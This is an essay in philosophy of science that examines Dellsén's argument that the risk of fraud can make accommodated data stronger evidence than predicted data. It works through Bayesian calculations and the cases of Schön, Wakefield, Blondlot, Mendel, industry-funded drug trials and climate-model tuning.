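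1. If the data are accurate, they make the hypothesis equally probable whether it predicted or accommodated them. The same holds if they are inaccurate.
2. The hypothesis is more probable if the data are accurate than if they are not.
3. After hearing the report, one should be more confident in the data if the hypothesis accommodated them than if it predicted them.

Condition 1 is designed to exclude every advantage that predictivists claim for prediction. Dellsén compares this to physicists ignoring friction when they study collisions. Condition 2 follows from the assumption that the data fit the hypothesis. The argument about motives is meant to support condition 3.

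Suppose a farmer reads reports from Ruth and Karl, who describe the same early ripening and propose the same hypothesis. The farmer would give the hypothesis a probability of 0.8 if the barley really ripened as reported, and 0.2 if it didn't. She is 98 per cent confident in Karl's data and 90 per cent confident in Ruth's. Jeffrey's rule gives:

Karl (accommodation): 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.788

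Ruth (prediction): 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74

The general proof is short. The probabilities of D and not-D add up to 1, so Jeffrey's formula is equivalent to

new P(H) = P(H | not-D) + [P(H | D) − P(H | not-D)] × new P(D).

In words, the farmer starts from the probability she would give the hypothesis if the data were false, then moves towards the probability she would give it if they were true, by an amount that depends on her confidence in the data. Both probabilities are the same for Ruth and Karl (condition 1), and the difference in square brackets is positive (condition 2). The farmer multiplies that difference by a larger number for Karl (condition 3), so the hypothesis is more probable on his report.

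The advantage equals the difference in square brackets times the difference in confidence, here 0.6 × 0.08, or 0.048. If the farmer began with even odds, data she was certain of would have a likelihood ratio of 4. Karl's report has a ratio of about 3.7 and Ruth's about 2.8, so an extra 8 percentage points of doubt lower the ratio by about a quarter.

### What the figure for confidence means

The 90 per cent in this example is how confident the farmer is in Ruth's data after taking everything into account, including how likely early ripening seemed beforehand. It is not the share of Ruth's reports that turn out to be true. If the farmer had been 95 per cent sure before the trial that the barley would ripen early, she would have given the hypothesis a probability of 0.77. A report of success that left her only 90 per cent sure would have lowered that probability to 0.74.

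Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, shows how badly this can mislead someone if it happens repeatedly. His imaginary microbiologist, Freya, wants to know which of two strains of bacteria she has. In strain A, each part she inspects has a 75 per cent chance of showing a certain characteristic, while in strain B every part shows it. She has strain B, but her instrument is poor, so after inspecting each of 40 parts she is only 70 per cent sure that it has the characteristic. If she starts with even odds and follows Jeffrey's rule, she ends up about 99 per cent sure that she has strain A.

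Before her first look, Freya should have given the characteristic a probability of 87.5 per cent, halfway between 75 and 100. Afterwards she is only 70 per cent sure of it, so her probability for strain A rises to 60 per cent, and it keeps rising with every look. Trpin considers this a fault in the rule, because Freya was right each time to think the characteristic more likely present than absent. One could also blame the figure she put into the rule, since a blurred glimpse of something she expected to see should hardly make her doubt it was there. Either way, a reader who treats "this laboratory is right nine times in ten" as her new confidence in the data risks making Freya's mistake.

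### When fraud is itself evidence about the hypothesis

Jeffrey's rule also requires a condition called rigidity, which is not among Dellsén's three. Whatever changes the farmer's confidence in the data must not change how probable the hypothesis is if the data are true, or how probable it is if they are false. In the example, the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 must stay the same after she reads the report.

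In *A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize*, Schwan and Stern (2017) use causal diagrams to work out when someone may use Jeffrey's rule. As Trpin explains it, their answer is that what the person learns must be connected to the hypothesis only through the data. Freya meets this requirement because the strain determines whether the characteristic is present, which in turn affects what she sees. For the barley case to meet it, the bacterium would have to affect Ruth's report only by affecting when the barley ripened.

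This can be true even if Ruth cheats. Suppose she runs the trial and lies about the result only if it fails. Once the farmer knows how the barley really ripened, Ruth's report gives no further evidence about the bacterium, so the 0.2 still stands. But the farmer has to consider the hypothesis when deciding how far to trust the data, because a useless bacterium makes a failed trial, and therefore a lie, more likely.

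Rigidity fails if Ruth never ran the trial. The farmer's 0.2 was her probability for the hypothesis given that a real trial had gone badly. Without a trial there is no bad result, so the farmer should return to her starting probability of 0.5. If this is the only way Ruth's data could be false, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.77, instead of 0.74. Doubt about the data therefore lowers the probability less than Dellsén's formula implies.

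But Ruth may have skipped the trial because a few pots in her greenhouse had already convinced her that the bacterium was useless. Fraud is then more likely if the hypothesis is false, even when the farmer knows that no trial took place. If fraud is nine times as likely when the hypothesis is false as when it is true, learning that Ruth invented the data should lower the farmer's probability for the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.1. Using 0.1 instead of 0.2 gives 0.73, slightly below Dellsén's figure.

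These changes are small and don't affect which report supports the hypothesis better. For Ruth's report to support it as well as Karl's, the farmer would need to give the hypothesis a probability of at least 0.68 after learning that Ruth's data were false. This could happen if people mostly falsified data for theories they had good independent reasons to believe. Some may have done so. The statistician W.F.R. Weldon, for example, was convinced that Gregor Mendel had manipulated his pea data, yet thought Mendel's theories substantially correct. But it seems far too charitable to assume that most fraud is like this.

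The farmer can avoid most of the problem by distinguishing more possibilities. Jeffrey's rule works with any number of them, so she can treat the trial succeeding, failing and never taking place as three separate cases. The rule gives the right answer if she has thought beforehand about what each case would imply about the bacterium, including why someone might skip a trial.

### Data that nobody needs to doubt

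Dellsén grants that accommodation sometimes has no such advantage. Someone who already knows whether the data are fraudulent learns nothing more about this by considering the scientist's motives. The clearest case is someone who gathered the data herself. She might have forgotten that she invented them, but Dellsén thinks this is too unlikely to matter in practice.

This exception fits badly with his decision to count unintentional distortion as fraud. Ruth can be nearly certain that she did not make up her ripening dates, but much less certain that she judged ripeness the same way on treated and untreated plots, particularly if she knew which were which. More than forty French scientists reported that they too had seen the effects of N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist. The exception therefore holds only for deliberate fraud. A scientist deciding how far to trust her own observations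 should still consider whether she had been hoping for the result.

He makes another exception for data that other researchers could very easily check, since it would be "comparatively foolish" to falsify them. He suspects that such data were fairly common in the early days of experimental science and have become rarer. This exception, too, applies best to deliberate fraud, because the prospect of a check may deter a liar but not someone who sincerely believes what she reports.

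Outside these exceptions, Dellsén thinks readers are almost never certain enough to ignore the possibility of fraud, and he cites surveys of scientific misconduct in support. He concludes that accommodation typically has the advantage he describes.

### Combining the advantages of prediction and accommodation

Whether accommodation is better overall depends on what else the reader knows. A successful prediction is supposed to indicate that a theory has some merit, such as Maher's reliable method or Lange's unity. It adds nothing for a reader who already knows whether the theory has that merit. Dellsén combines this with the question of fraud to get four cases.

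| | Reader already knows whether the data are fraudulent | Reader does not know whether the data are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader already knows whether the theory has the merit** | No difference | Accommodation is better |
| **Reader does not know whether the theory has the merit** | Prediction is better | Each has an advantage, with no general winner |

Suppose we judge a theory by whether a reliable method produced it. If the farmer timed the barley herself but doesn't know how Ruth arrived at her hypothesis, a successful prediction should impress her more than a hypothesis that came after the data. Suppose instead that the farmer has only Ruth's word for the ripening dates, but knows that Ruth picked the bacterium at random from a catalogue. The hypothesis's success tells the farmer nothing about Ruth's method, and she has some reason to wish that the data had come first. If the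 farmer both timed the barley and knows about the catalogue, it makes no difference whether the data or the hypothesis came first.

Dellsén is most interested in the case where accommodation is better, because it reverses the usual preference for prediction. But he thinks most real cases belong in the bottom right of the table, where readers are unsure about both the theory and the data.

According to Dellsén, the advantage of accommodation depends partly on how much more probable the hypothesis would be if the data were accurate than if they were not. In the barley example, that difference was 0.6. If the same data had barely supported the hypothesis and the difference had been 0.1, the extra doubt about Ruth's data would have lowered the probability of her hypothesis by less than one percentage point. The difference depends on how well the hypothesis fits the data, not on which came first.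 Dellsén therefore expects prediction to give more support in some such cases and accommodation in others, and thinks that finding out which requires examining each case.

The barley example shows what such an examination might look like. Suppose condition 1 no longer holds, and accurate data now support a hypothesis more if it predicted them. The farmer still gives Karl's hypothesis a probability of 0.788. Ruth's would be equally probable if data known to be accurate would raise it to about 0.853 instead of 0.8. Such data would need a likelihood ratio of about 5.8 for Ruth's prediction, compared with 4 for Karl's accommodation. If the farmer trusted Ruth's data at 97 per cent instead of 90, about 0.806 would be enough, so even a slight sign of merit in the theory would outweigh the risk of fraud.

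Dellsén doubts that working scientists could make such estimates. He suggests that this may be why historians have found so many cases in which scientists did not prefer prediction, since scientists who can't tell which advantage is larger may as well treat the two as equal for most purposes. This is possible, but the historical cases would look the same if those scientists had never considered fraud and saw no merit in prediction. The explanation also fits poorly with Schindler's survey, in which more than half of the natural scientists preferred prediction. Dellsén hopes to ask scientists which they would prefer in each of his four cases.

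He also suggests that an ideal scientific community would probably include both people who predict and people who accommodate. Sceptics who suspect fraud in a politically contested field, such as climate science, would then have some evidence they could not reasonably dismiss as fraudulent. How much difference this should make depends on how much less trustworthy predicted data are. The proof works for any gap in confidence, however small, and Dellsén's argument about motives gives a reason to expect a gap but does not measure its size.

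## Whether the motive comes from predicting or from having a stake

Ruth, the agronomist in the barley example, predicted a result, wanted it, and kept the field notebook herself. Dellsén traces the extra risk of fraud to the prediction. But real cases include every combination of predicting a result, wanting it, and controlling the evidence. For example, people sometimes predict events they have no power over, and people who have predicted nothing may still badly want their own data to come out a certain way.

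| | Someone with a stake controlled the data | Nobody with a stake controlled the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | Jan Hendrik Schön's measurements on organic crystals, 2000–2002 | The discovery of Neptune, 1846 |
| **Accommodated** | René Blondlot's first observations of N-rays, 1903 | Climate models tuned to existing temperature records |

Predicting a result isn't enough to make the data suspect. Neptune was predicted, and it exists. Schön's crystal results were also predicted, but he invented the data. Blondlot thought he saw N-rays, which don't exist, without having predicted them. We can't tell from so few cases how often such things happen, but they suggest that the danger comes from wanting a result and being able to influence it.

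### Predictions that nobody was in a position to fake

In 1846 Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet ought to be. He had a lot to gain from being right, but he didn't make the observation himself. He wrote from Paris to Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, and asked him to look. Galle found Neptune the night the letter arrived, about one degree from the place Le Verrier had given. Galle may have wanted the credit too, but any observatory with a good telescope could check his observation.

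Old measurements are even less open to manipulation. On Worrall's account, Copernicus's astronomy predicted the backward motion of Mars. Babylonian astronomers were recording the planet's movements some two thousand years before Copernicus, and they could not have altered their records to favour a theory that didn't yet exist. The argument about motives therefore doesn't apply here, just as it doesn't apply to Mercury's orbit.

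Dellsén could answer that he is comparing averages. Someone who knows only that a theory predicted its data can't rule out that an interested party produced the data, so she should still be a little more cautious than if the theory had accommodated them. That seems right, but once she knows who took the measurements, when, and what they hoped to find, she learns little more about whether the data are genuine from the fact that the theory predicted them.

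### Schön's crystals

Schön, a young physicist at Bell Laboratories, reported turning organic materials into superconductors and lasers, and building a transistor from a single molecule. He wrote seven articles in November 2001 alone. In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) examined 24 allegations against him and found misconduct in 16.

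He had almost complete control of the evidence. With minor exceptions, he built the devices, measured them and processed the data alone, and no colleague witnessed any of the most important physical results. He had deleted nearly all the raw files, saying his computer lacked memory, and no working device survived. The investigators had to rely largely on processed data embedded in electronic drafts of his papers.

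One draft contained two curves that were supposed to show the resistance of a plastic under different conditions. According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), one curve was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Elsewhere Schön had replaced measurements with a calculated curve. He told the committee he felt "a smoother curve would look much better".

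Most of the predictions, however, were other people's. Dellsén describes Schön as fitting his results to theories that physicists already accepted. The historian David Kaiser, reviewing a book on the case for American Scientist (2009), adds that journal referees helped without meaning to. When sceptical referees asked whether Schön had checked for a given effect or measured a given quantity, he sent back data that matched their predictions.

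He sometimes misjudged what physicists would expect. Beasley and colleagues put some allegations in a separate category because the results contradicted known physics. One set of figures for the voltage at which his insulating films broke down followed a bell curve almost perfectly, although physicists expected a different distribution. According to Physics Today, he would have needed 5,000 measurements to get such precision.

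Goodstein (2002) lists three conditions he found in every case of scientific misconduct he had studied, in *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön*. The scientist is under career pressure, thinks he knows the right answer, and works in a field where nobody expects results to repeat exactly. Schön met all three. Even after the report on his case, he wrote that he had observed the effects and believed others would reproduce them.

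Schön's beliefs matter to his motive for fraud, though they may be irrelevant to his guilt. A reviewer in Physics World's *Confronting fraud in science* considers them irrelevant because the fraud was so plainly premeditated. But someone who expects honest experiments to confirm his result later has less to fear from inventing the data now, whether the theory is his own or someone else's. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, similarly wondered whether only a "true believer" would take such a risk, in the hope of credit once others confirmed the result.

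As Goodstein himself says, his conditions are not a test for fraud, because they are often present and misconduct is very rare. Any argument from famous frauds has the same weakness, since most of the frauds we know about may involve a prediction only because most experiments do.

Others also had a stake in Schön's success. Bell Labs' Physical Research Laboratory lost half its staff between 1997 and 2001, and its parent company's chief executive was praising his work to investors. *Science*, which wanted more papers in his field, published his over 25 per cent faster than its average. None of these people handled the data, but they influenced how closely anyone checked it.

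### Wakefield's syndrome

In February 1998 the surgeon Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues at the Royal Free medical school in London published a paper in the *Lancet* on twelve children with developmental problems. It said that the parents of eight of them linked the onset of symptoms to the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). On average, the paper reported, those symptoms began 6.3 days after the injection. (Dellsén gives the reported interval as within three days, but the paper's range was 1 to 14.)

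Deer (2011), in *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed*, reports that Wakefield and a solicitor named Richard Barr had described "a new syndrome" in a confidential application for legal aid before anyone investigated the children in Wakefield's paper. Barr was preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers, and he told the legal aid board that a clear time link between vaccination and symptoms would help the case. A reader would have taken the paper for accommodation, because it read as if doctors had examined some puzzling patients and noticed what they had in common.

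So Wakefield had made a prediction and concealed it. He also had a large stake in the result, since the legal work eventually brought him £435,643 plus expenses. Deer also found a business plan, based on a patent Wakefield had filed in 1995, for a company selling diagnostic tests for measles virus in the bowel. It forecast a turnover of up to £72.5 million a year. Money seems to have mattered here, although Goodstein thought that scientists who fake data are not after simple monetary gain.

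The data consisted largely of parents' recollections and hospital notes, and Wakefield decided how the paper used them. The records showed that eleven of the twelve families blamed the vaccine, with symptoms starting up to four months after it. A draft that circulated six months before publication reported nine such families and a longest interval of 56 days. The published paper reported eight families and a longest interval of 14 days. Leaving out families who agreed with him made his case stronger, because symptoms then seemed to follow the vaccine much more closely.

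A colleague noted that one boy had been pale a week or so after his injection, and put question marks beside "fever" and "delirious". According to Deer, Wakefield dropped the question marks and reported delirium as the boy's first behavioural symptom, seven days after vaccination. The *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, and the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, struck him off the medical register. Wakefield has denied fraud.

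Barr's newsletter had asked clients to get in touch if their children had certain bowel symptoms, and campaigners against the vaccine had sent several of the families to Wakefield. Children who reached the hospital this way were bound to have developmental problems, bowel complaints and worried parents, so the study would have found the two conditions together even without any alteration.

Anyone in 1998 who followed the advice to put more trust in accommodated data would have trusted Wakefield's paper too much. Knowing who was paying him would have warned them far better than anything disclosed in the paper about whether the theory or the evidence came first.

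### Blondlot's sparks

In 1903, Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, was trying to find out whether X-rays are polarized. He used a small electric spark between two wires as a detector and judged its brightness by eye. The spark seemed to brighten slightly when X-rays could not have been the cause, so he proposed a new kind of radiation and called it N-rays, after Nancy.

Dellsén includes N-rays among the cases in which scientists made data fit a hypothesis they already held. That describes the later N-ray work better than Blondlot's first observations. He had no N-ray theory to protect when he made them, and he designed the hypothesis afterwards to accommodate them. But he was hoping to see some change in the spark, and he judged by eye whether it had changed.

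The forty or more French scientists who then confirmed the effect were testing Blondlot's prediction. According to Dellsén, their stake was national pride, because French science had been losing prestige and N-rays looked like a triumph. Blondlot won the Leconte Prize in 1904. That year the American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the effect depended on, but the observers kept reporting the effect.

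Most of these people probably believed what they reported. Dellsén allows for them by including hypotheses that a scientist's "colleagues" have formulated as well as the scientist's own. This makes his argument more plausible, but it also ties the motive less closely to the act of predicting. The French observers shared Blondlot's hope about the result and used the same method of measurement, which let that hope affect what they saw.

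### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance implies that if you cross yellow-seeded with green-seeded peas and then breed from the offspring, the next generation should have three yellow seeds for every green one. In 1866 he reported 6,022 yellow seeds and 2,001 green ones, a ratio of 3.01 to 1. An exact 3 to 1 ratio would have given about 6,017 and 2,006.

That result isn't suspicious by itself, because if the true ratio is 3 to 1, an honest count of 8,023 seeds will come at least this close about one time in ten. But many of Mendel's other results were also close. In 1936 the statistician R.A. Fisher combined all the experiments and calculated that chance would produce such good agreement only about 7 times in 100,000. He concluded that somebody had falsified the data from most, if not all, of the experiments to match what Mendel expected.

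Fisher also found a place where Mendel's figures seemed to match an expectation that was slightly wrong. Some of the plants that show a dominant trait are hybrids, which carry the other trait unseen, and the theory says there should be two hybrids for every pure plant. Mendel told them apart by growing ten offspring from each plant. If any showed the hidden trait, the parent was a hybrid. Each offspring of a hybrid has a three in four chance of not showing it, so the probability that all ten fail to show it is

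(3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.056.

The test should therefore miss about one hybrid in eighteen. Mendel tested 600 plants this way. About 400 of them should have been hybrids, so he should have detected about 378, but he reported 399. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than one time in twenty.

Mendel's defenders reply that he may have grown more than ten offspring from some plants to be sure of having ten, which would have identified more of the hybrids. They add that some seeds and plants are hard to classify, and knowing the expected ratio can easily bias how an observer classifies the doubtful ones. He may also have stopped counting when a ratio looked right. The geneticists Daniel Hartl and Daniel Fairbanks concluded in 2007 that the charge of deliberate falsification lacked convincing support. Their conclusion is compatible with a bias that Mendel never noticed, which Dellsén would still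 call fraud.

Mendel predicted the ratios and kept the plants, but he gained little from either. He was a friar in Brno, and scientists largely ignored his paper for more than thirty years. Fisher found it implausible that Mendel had cheated and suggested that an assistant had. If so, the assistant had not made the prediction and presumably falsified the counts just to please Mendel.

Dellsén argues that Weldon and Fisher would have had no reason for suspicion if Mendel had gathered his data independently of the hypothesis. But we don't know how early Mendel had the 3 to 1 ratio in mind. If he first noticed it in his own counts, his hypothesis accommodated those counts and predicted only the later ones. Either way, he knew what he was hoping to find by the time he tested his 600 plants.

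### What accommodators want

Choi's objection that accommodators have favourite hypotheses too is stronger when we consider what they need to publish. Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012), in *Scientific Utopia*, argue that the need to publish is a conflict of interest in its own right. Journals in the social and behavioural sciences commonly reject 70 to 90 per cent of submissions, and over 90 per cent of published results in psychology are positive. Karl, who recorded ripening dates with no hypothesis in mind, can propose whatever hypothesis fits his data. But if all his plots ripen on the same day, he has nothing a journal is likely to print, so he needs to find a pattern, even if he doesn't mind which one.

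Dellsén would probably answer that predictors have these motives too, and that answer still holds. Ruth also needs something to publish, and it has to be early ripening. Karl probably has less reason to cheat, because he has more ways to succeed honestly.

However, if Karl compares enough features of his plots, luck alone will probably give him a striking result, as in Mayo's infant-care example. His numbers would be genuine, but the hypothesis he built on them could easily be worthless. Dellsén's first condition sets such cases aside, but in practice having more ways to succeed often makes accurate data weaker evidence, even though it removes the need to falsify data.

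Nosek and colleagues describe a study in which two of them had predicted that political moderates would judge shades of grey more accurately than people on the far left or right. They tested 1,979 people and found the effect (p = 0.01), though they had not fixed their method of analysis beforehand. The result would have made an excellent paper for Motyl, who was about to look for a job. Before writing it up, they repeated the study with 1,300 people, enough to detect an effect of the original size 99.5 per cent of the time, and did not find the effect (p = 0.59). They admit they wondered at first why they had repeated the study, and say that any temptation to publish only the first one disappeared because their lab mates knew about the second.

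No one in this story falsified anything. Nosek and colleagues think most scientists resist outright lying because it is easy to recognize as wrong. Practices that are sometimes reasonable, such as dismissing a failed study as a pilot or collecting data until an effect appears, are more dangerous. Nosek and colleagues also point out that people who get a surprising result tend to remember having expected it. Some of the predictions in journals must therefore be accommodations by researchers who have forgotten that the result came first.

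Someone can also have a stake without having predicted anything or collected any data. Fisher, who had been alert to the bias in Mendel's pea data, was a smoker, and in the 1950s he rejected the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. He had a principled reason, since nobody had run a randomized trial. Choi thinks motivated reasoning may also have influenced Fisher when he reanalysed other people's observations to try to disprove the link. Although he couldn't change those observations, he could still influence how his readers interpreted them.

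### How many scientists admit to misconduct

Daniele Fanelli combined earlier surveys in 2009. According to Dellsén's summary, 2 per cent of scientists admitted to "fabricating, falsifying or modifying data", and 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had. The first figure is probably too low, because people don't like to confess. The second could be too high or too low, since several people may know about the same case while other cases stay secret.

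A later Dutch survey of about 6,800 respondents used a method in which each answer to the most sensitive questions depended partly on chance, so that a "yes" did not incriminate anyone. By its estimates, published in 2022, 4.3 per cent had fabricated data within the previous three years and 4.2 per cent had falsified some. The difference from Fanelli's figure may come from the method, the country or the questions.

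These are percentages of scientists, and the percentage of false data sets could be very different. A person who once altered a measurement may have published fifty honest papers, while Schön published many false ones. Discovered cases are no better a guide to how many data sets are false. Nosek and colleagues mention that the three most prominent fraud cases in psychology came to light because colleagues, often junior ones, reported what they had seen in the laboratory, not because other scientists published contrary results.

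The figures are high enough to support Dellsén's argument that readers shouldn't ignore the possibility of fraud, but they don't support his further claim that fraud is "considerably less common" when data are accommodated, because neither figure separates people who had predicted their results from people who hadn't. The 8-point difference in the farmer's confidence in Ruth and Karl was invented, and these surveys give no reason to expect one that large. Honest self-deception could widen the gap, but a survey can't count people who don't know they have done anything wrong.

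### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Clinical trials offer a better comparison because almost all of them test a prediction, usually that a treatment will help, whether or not the treatment's manufacturer pays for the trial. Comparing manufacturer-funded trials with the others therefore comes closer to showing the effect of a financial stake by itself.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review of 75 papers with searches up to 2015, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked. At that ratio, if 50 in every 100 independent studies favour a product, about 64 in every 100 industry-sponsored studies do. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.17 to 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An earlier edition, which pooled 1,588 studies, found a similar ratio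 of 1.24.

The papers' conclusions followed the same pattern, with a ratio of 1.34. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers had usable figures on harmful side effects, and the interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to draw any conclusion from.

Fraud could explain some of this, but a company has many easier ways to get a favourable result. It may test only drugs that already look promising, which should make its trials succeed more often. It may compare its drug with a placebo, or with too low a dose of a rival. It can enrol the patients most likely to benefit, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, mentions study design, subject selection and data analysis as places where bias may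 remain even though registries now list trials in advance.

The Cochrane reviewers also checked for the usual signs of a badly run trial and found company trials no worse than the others. Company trials were somewhat better at blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who received the drug. A stake can evidently go with more favourable results even when the measurements are sound. Dellsén's definition of fraud covers very little of this, because a trial can accurately measure a drug against a weak competitor.

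### Climate models and other people's thermometers

Dellsén ends with climate science, where he thinks accommodation could help persuade sceptics. A climate model contains some quantities that physics doesn't determine exactly, such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. Modellers adjust these until the model reproduces existing records, a practice called tuning. Critics often treat tuning as a weakness, because a model may match the past through errors that happen to cancel out. Dellsén considers it a legitimate source of support and, because the records came first, an additional reason to trust the models.

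This is convincing for the oldest readings. A ship's officer who took the sea's temperature in 1890 had no stake in a climate model. But the idea that carbon dioxide warms the planet is older than most of the record, since Svante Arrhenius published a calculation of the effect in 1896. The scientists who now combine the readings into a global average have to correct for weather stations that moved and changes in how ships measured the water. They know what most of their colleagues expect. Sceptics have accused them of adjusting the figures to match, and tuning a model to the finished record does not answer that accusation.

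A better answer is that several groups have compiled the temperature record separately and obtained similar results. The physicist Richard Muller, who led one of them, had doubted the existing records and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate the warming they showed, but he ended up confirming it.

The same safeguards apply to predictions made with a model. Suppose modellers tune a model to temperatures up to 1990 and then use it to calculate temperatures for the next thirty years. They have accommodated the earlier temperatures and predicted the later ones, but much the same network of stations, ships and satellites records both, and the modellers have no more control over one set than the other.

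## How much weight fabrication and selective disclosure remove

A reader can't learn from surveys of misconduct how likely it is that one particular success is false, but she can calculate how much a given risk should lower her confidence. The physicist Edwin Jaynes described the starting point for this calculation in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, his discussion of a set of telepathy experiments. Because he had not been there, he could affirm only that Soal and Bateman had reported the experiments in 1954, not that the experiments took place or that the data were obtained properly.

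A reader of Ruth's barley paper is in the same position. She knows that Ruth reported early ripening, but not whether the barley did ripen early. She should therefore ask how probable Ruth's report is if the bacterium works, and how probable it is if the bacterium doesn't work.

### The likelihood ratio of a report

Suppose Ruth's trial has a 0.9 chance of succeeding if the bacterium works and a 0.05 chance if it is useless. Let f be the chance that a failed trial appears in print as a success, because Ruth invented the dates, dropped the late plots or honestly misjudged what was ripe. A reported success can then come about in two ways. Either the trial succeeded, or it failed and Ruth reported a success anyway. Adding the two gives a likelihood ratio of

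(0.9 + 0.1f) / (0.05 + 0.95f).

| Chance that a failure appears as a success (f) | Likelihood ratio of a reported success | Probability that the bacterium works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 9.3 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% |

These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured f for barley trials or anything much like them, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A small risk of faking weakens the evidence a lot because almost all of its effect is on the bottom of the fraction. If the bacterium works, Ruth will probably succeed honestly and have nothing to fake. If it is useless, she will probably fail, which gives her an opportunity to cheat. Raising f from 0 to 0.05 barely changes the top, from 0.9 to 0.905, but nearly doubles the bottom, from 0.05 to 0.0975.

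The formula assumes that Ruth never reports a success as a failure, and that she is equally likely to misreport a failed trial whether or not the bacterium works. The formula is the same if f is instead the chance that she skips the trial and announces success.

If f is 0.1, a reader who started with even odds should be about 90 per cent confident that the data are real, as the farmer was about Ruth's. Jeffrey conditionalization then gives 86 per cent, the same as the table. But f is safer to reason with than this confidence, which already depends on how likely the reader thought early ripening was.

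### Why a surprising success adds little

Suppose Ruth names the exact day on which her barley will ripen, and a useless bacterium would give her only one chance in a thousand of being right. If she is certain to report honestly, her success has a likelihood ratio of 900. If f is 0.05, the ratio is

0.905 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 17.8.

So the one-in-a-thousand prediction is worth no more than a one-in-twenty prediction from someone who never misreports. Even a one-in-a-million prediction would have a ratio of only 18.1. When f is small, the ratio can't rise much above 1/f, however surprising the prediction is. It would reach half of the original 900 only if readers thought that Ruth misreports no more than about one failure in a thousand.

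When the bacterium is useless, a reported success is either luck or misreporting. With f at 0.05, the two are about equally likely for the ordinary prediction, but for the one-in-a-thousand prediction the probability of misreporting is 98 per cent. Jaynes reasoned this way about telepathy. If someone initially thinks deception is more probable than telepathy, more astonishing scores should mainly strengthen her belief in deception.

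Some reports of improbable events are still credible. If a neighbour says her raffle ticket was number 48,213, we believe her, although any other number was just as likely. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) works out a related case, in which many people report a common event and one person reports an uncommon one. Even if three other reports of the uncommon event are known to be false, its probability given the remaining report is still roughly 0.2.

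The neighbour is believable because, if she were lying, she would have no reason to choose 48,213 over any other number. Ruth's prediction removes this reassurance, because everyone knows in advance which result she would report if she invented one. Karl could invent data too, but without a prior hypothesis his inventions could take many forms, so any particular false report from him is less likely. This supports Dellsén's view only modestly, because Karl would presumably invent something publishable, which narrows the possibilities.

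Several independent reports can overcome the limit that possible fabrication places on the weight of a single report. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in criminal cases, compares one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten billion to ten independent pieces with a ratio of 10 each. The two are equally strong if none of the evidence could be false. But if each piece has even a slight chance of being false, perhaps because investigators fabricated it, the ten pieces together are stronger than the single piece.

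Suppose each piece would certainly turn up if the suspect were guilty, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone would fabricate it if it did not turn up on its own. The single piece then has a likelihood ratio of about 100, while the ten together still have a ratio of about four billion. The second figure assumes that the fabrications are independent. If Ruth supplied all ten pieces, and a single decision to cheat would have led her to fabricate every missing piece, the combined ratio would fall to about 100.

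### Admitted failures

Now suppose that Ruth reports a failure. The trial must have failed and she must have chosen to admit it, so the likelihood ratio is

0.1(1 − f) / 0.95(1 − f) = 0.1 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105.

An admitted failure favours the view that the bacterium is useless by about 9.5 to 1, whatever f is, because the chance of misreporting cancels out. Even if Ruth disguised nine failures in ten, a failure she admitted would count as much as one reported by a perfectly honest person. A success she reported would have a ratio of only 1.09, making it nearly worthless as evidence.

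Nosek and his colleagues wanted their result on shades of grey to be real, so readers can believe them when they report that they failed to repeat it.

The cancellation depends on the predictor not wanting the failure. If a company reports that a rival's drug failed, readers should treat the report as they would a report that the company's own drug succeeded, because the company hoped for that result. The misreporting rate might also depend on whether the hypothesis is true. If scientists are more willing to cover up a failed trial when their theory is true, perhaps because they have good independent reasons to think the failure was a fluke, then an admitted failure counts somewhat more heavily against the theory.

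### Hidden attempts

A researcher can mislead readers without publishing a single false result. Suppose Ruth runs k independent trials and, if any succeed, publishes one of the successes and says nothing about the rest. A working bacterium fails every trial with probability 0.1ᵏ, and a useless one with probability 0.95ᵏ. The published success therefore has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − 0.1ᵏ) / (1 − 0.95ᵏ).

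| Trials run (k) | Chance of at least one success with a useless bacterium | Likelihood ratio of the published success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18 |
| 2 | 10% | 10.2 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 |

Publishing one success from five trials removes about as much evidential weight as disguising one failure in six. But an inspector who checked Ruth's notebook for the published trial would find nothing wrong with it. The same arithmetic applies to a company that tests several versions of an AI model and publishes only the best score.

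*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa 2026) uses essentially the same formula for the chance of a convincing result when the claim is false. It is about scientists who use generative AI, which makes it easy to try many prompts and analyses and keep the most convincing output. In its main example, a false claim has a 0.02 chance of looking convincing in a single analysis, and a true one has a 0.9 chance. The ratio of the true claim's chance to the false claim's is 45 for one analysis and about 2.7 for the best of twenty.

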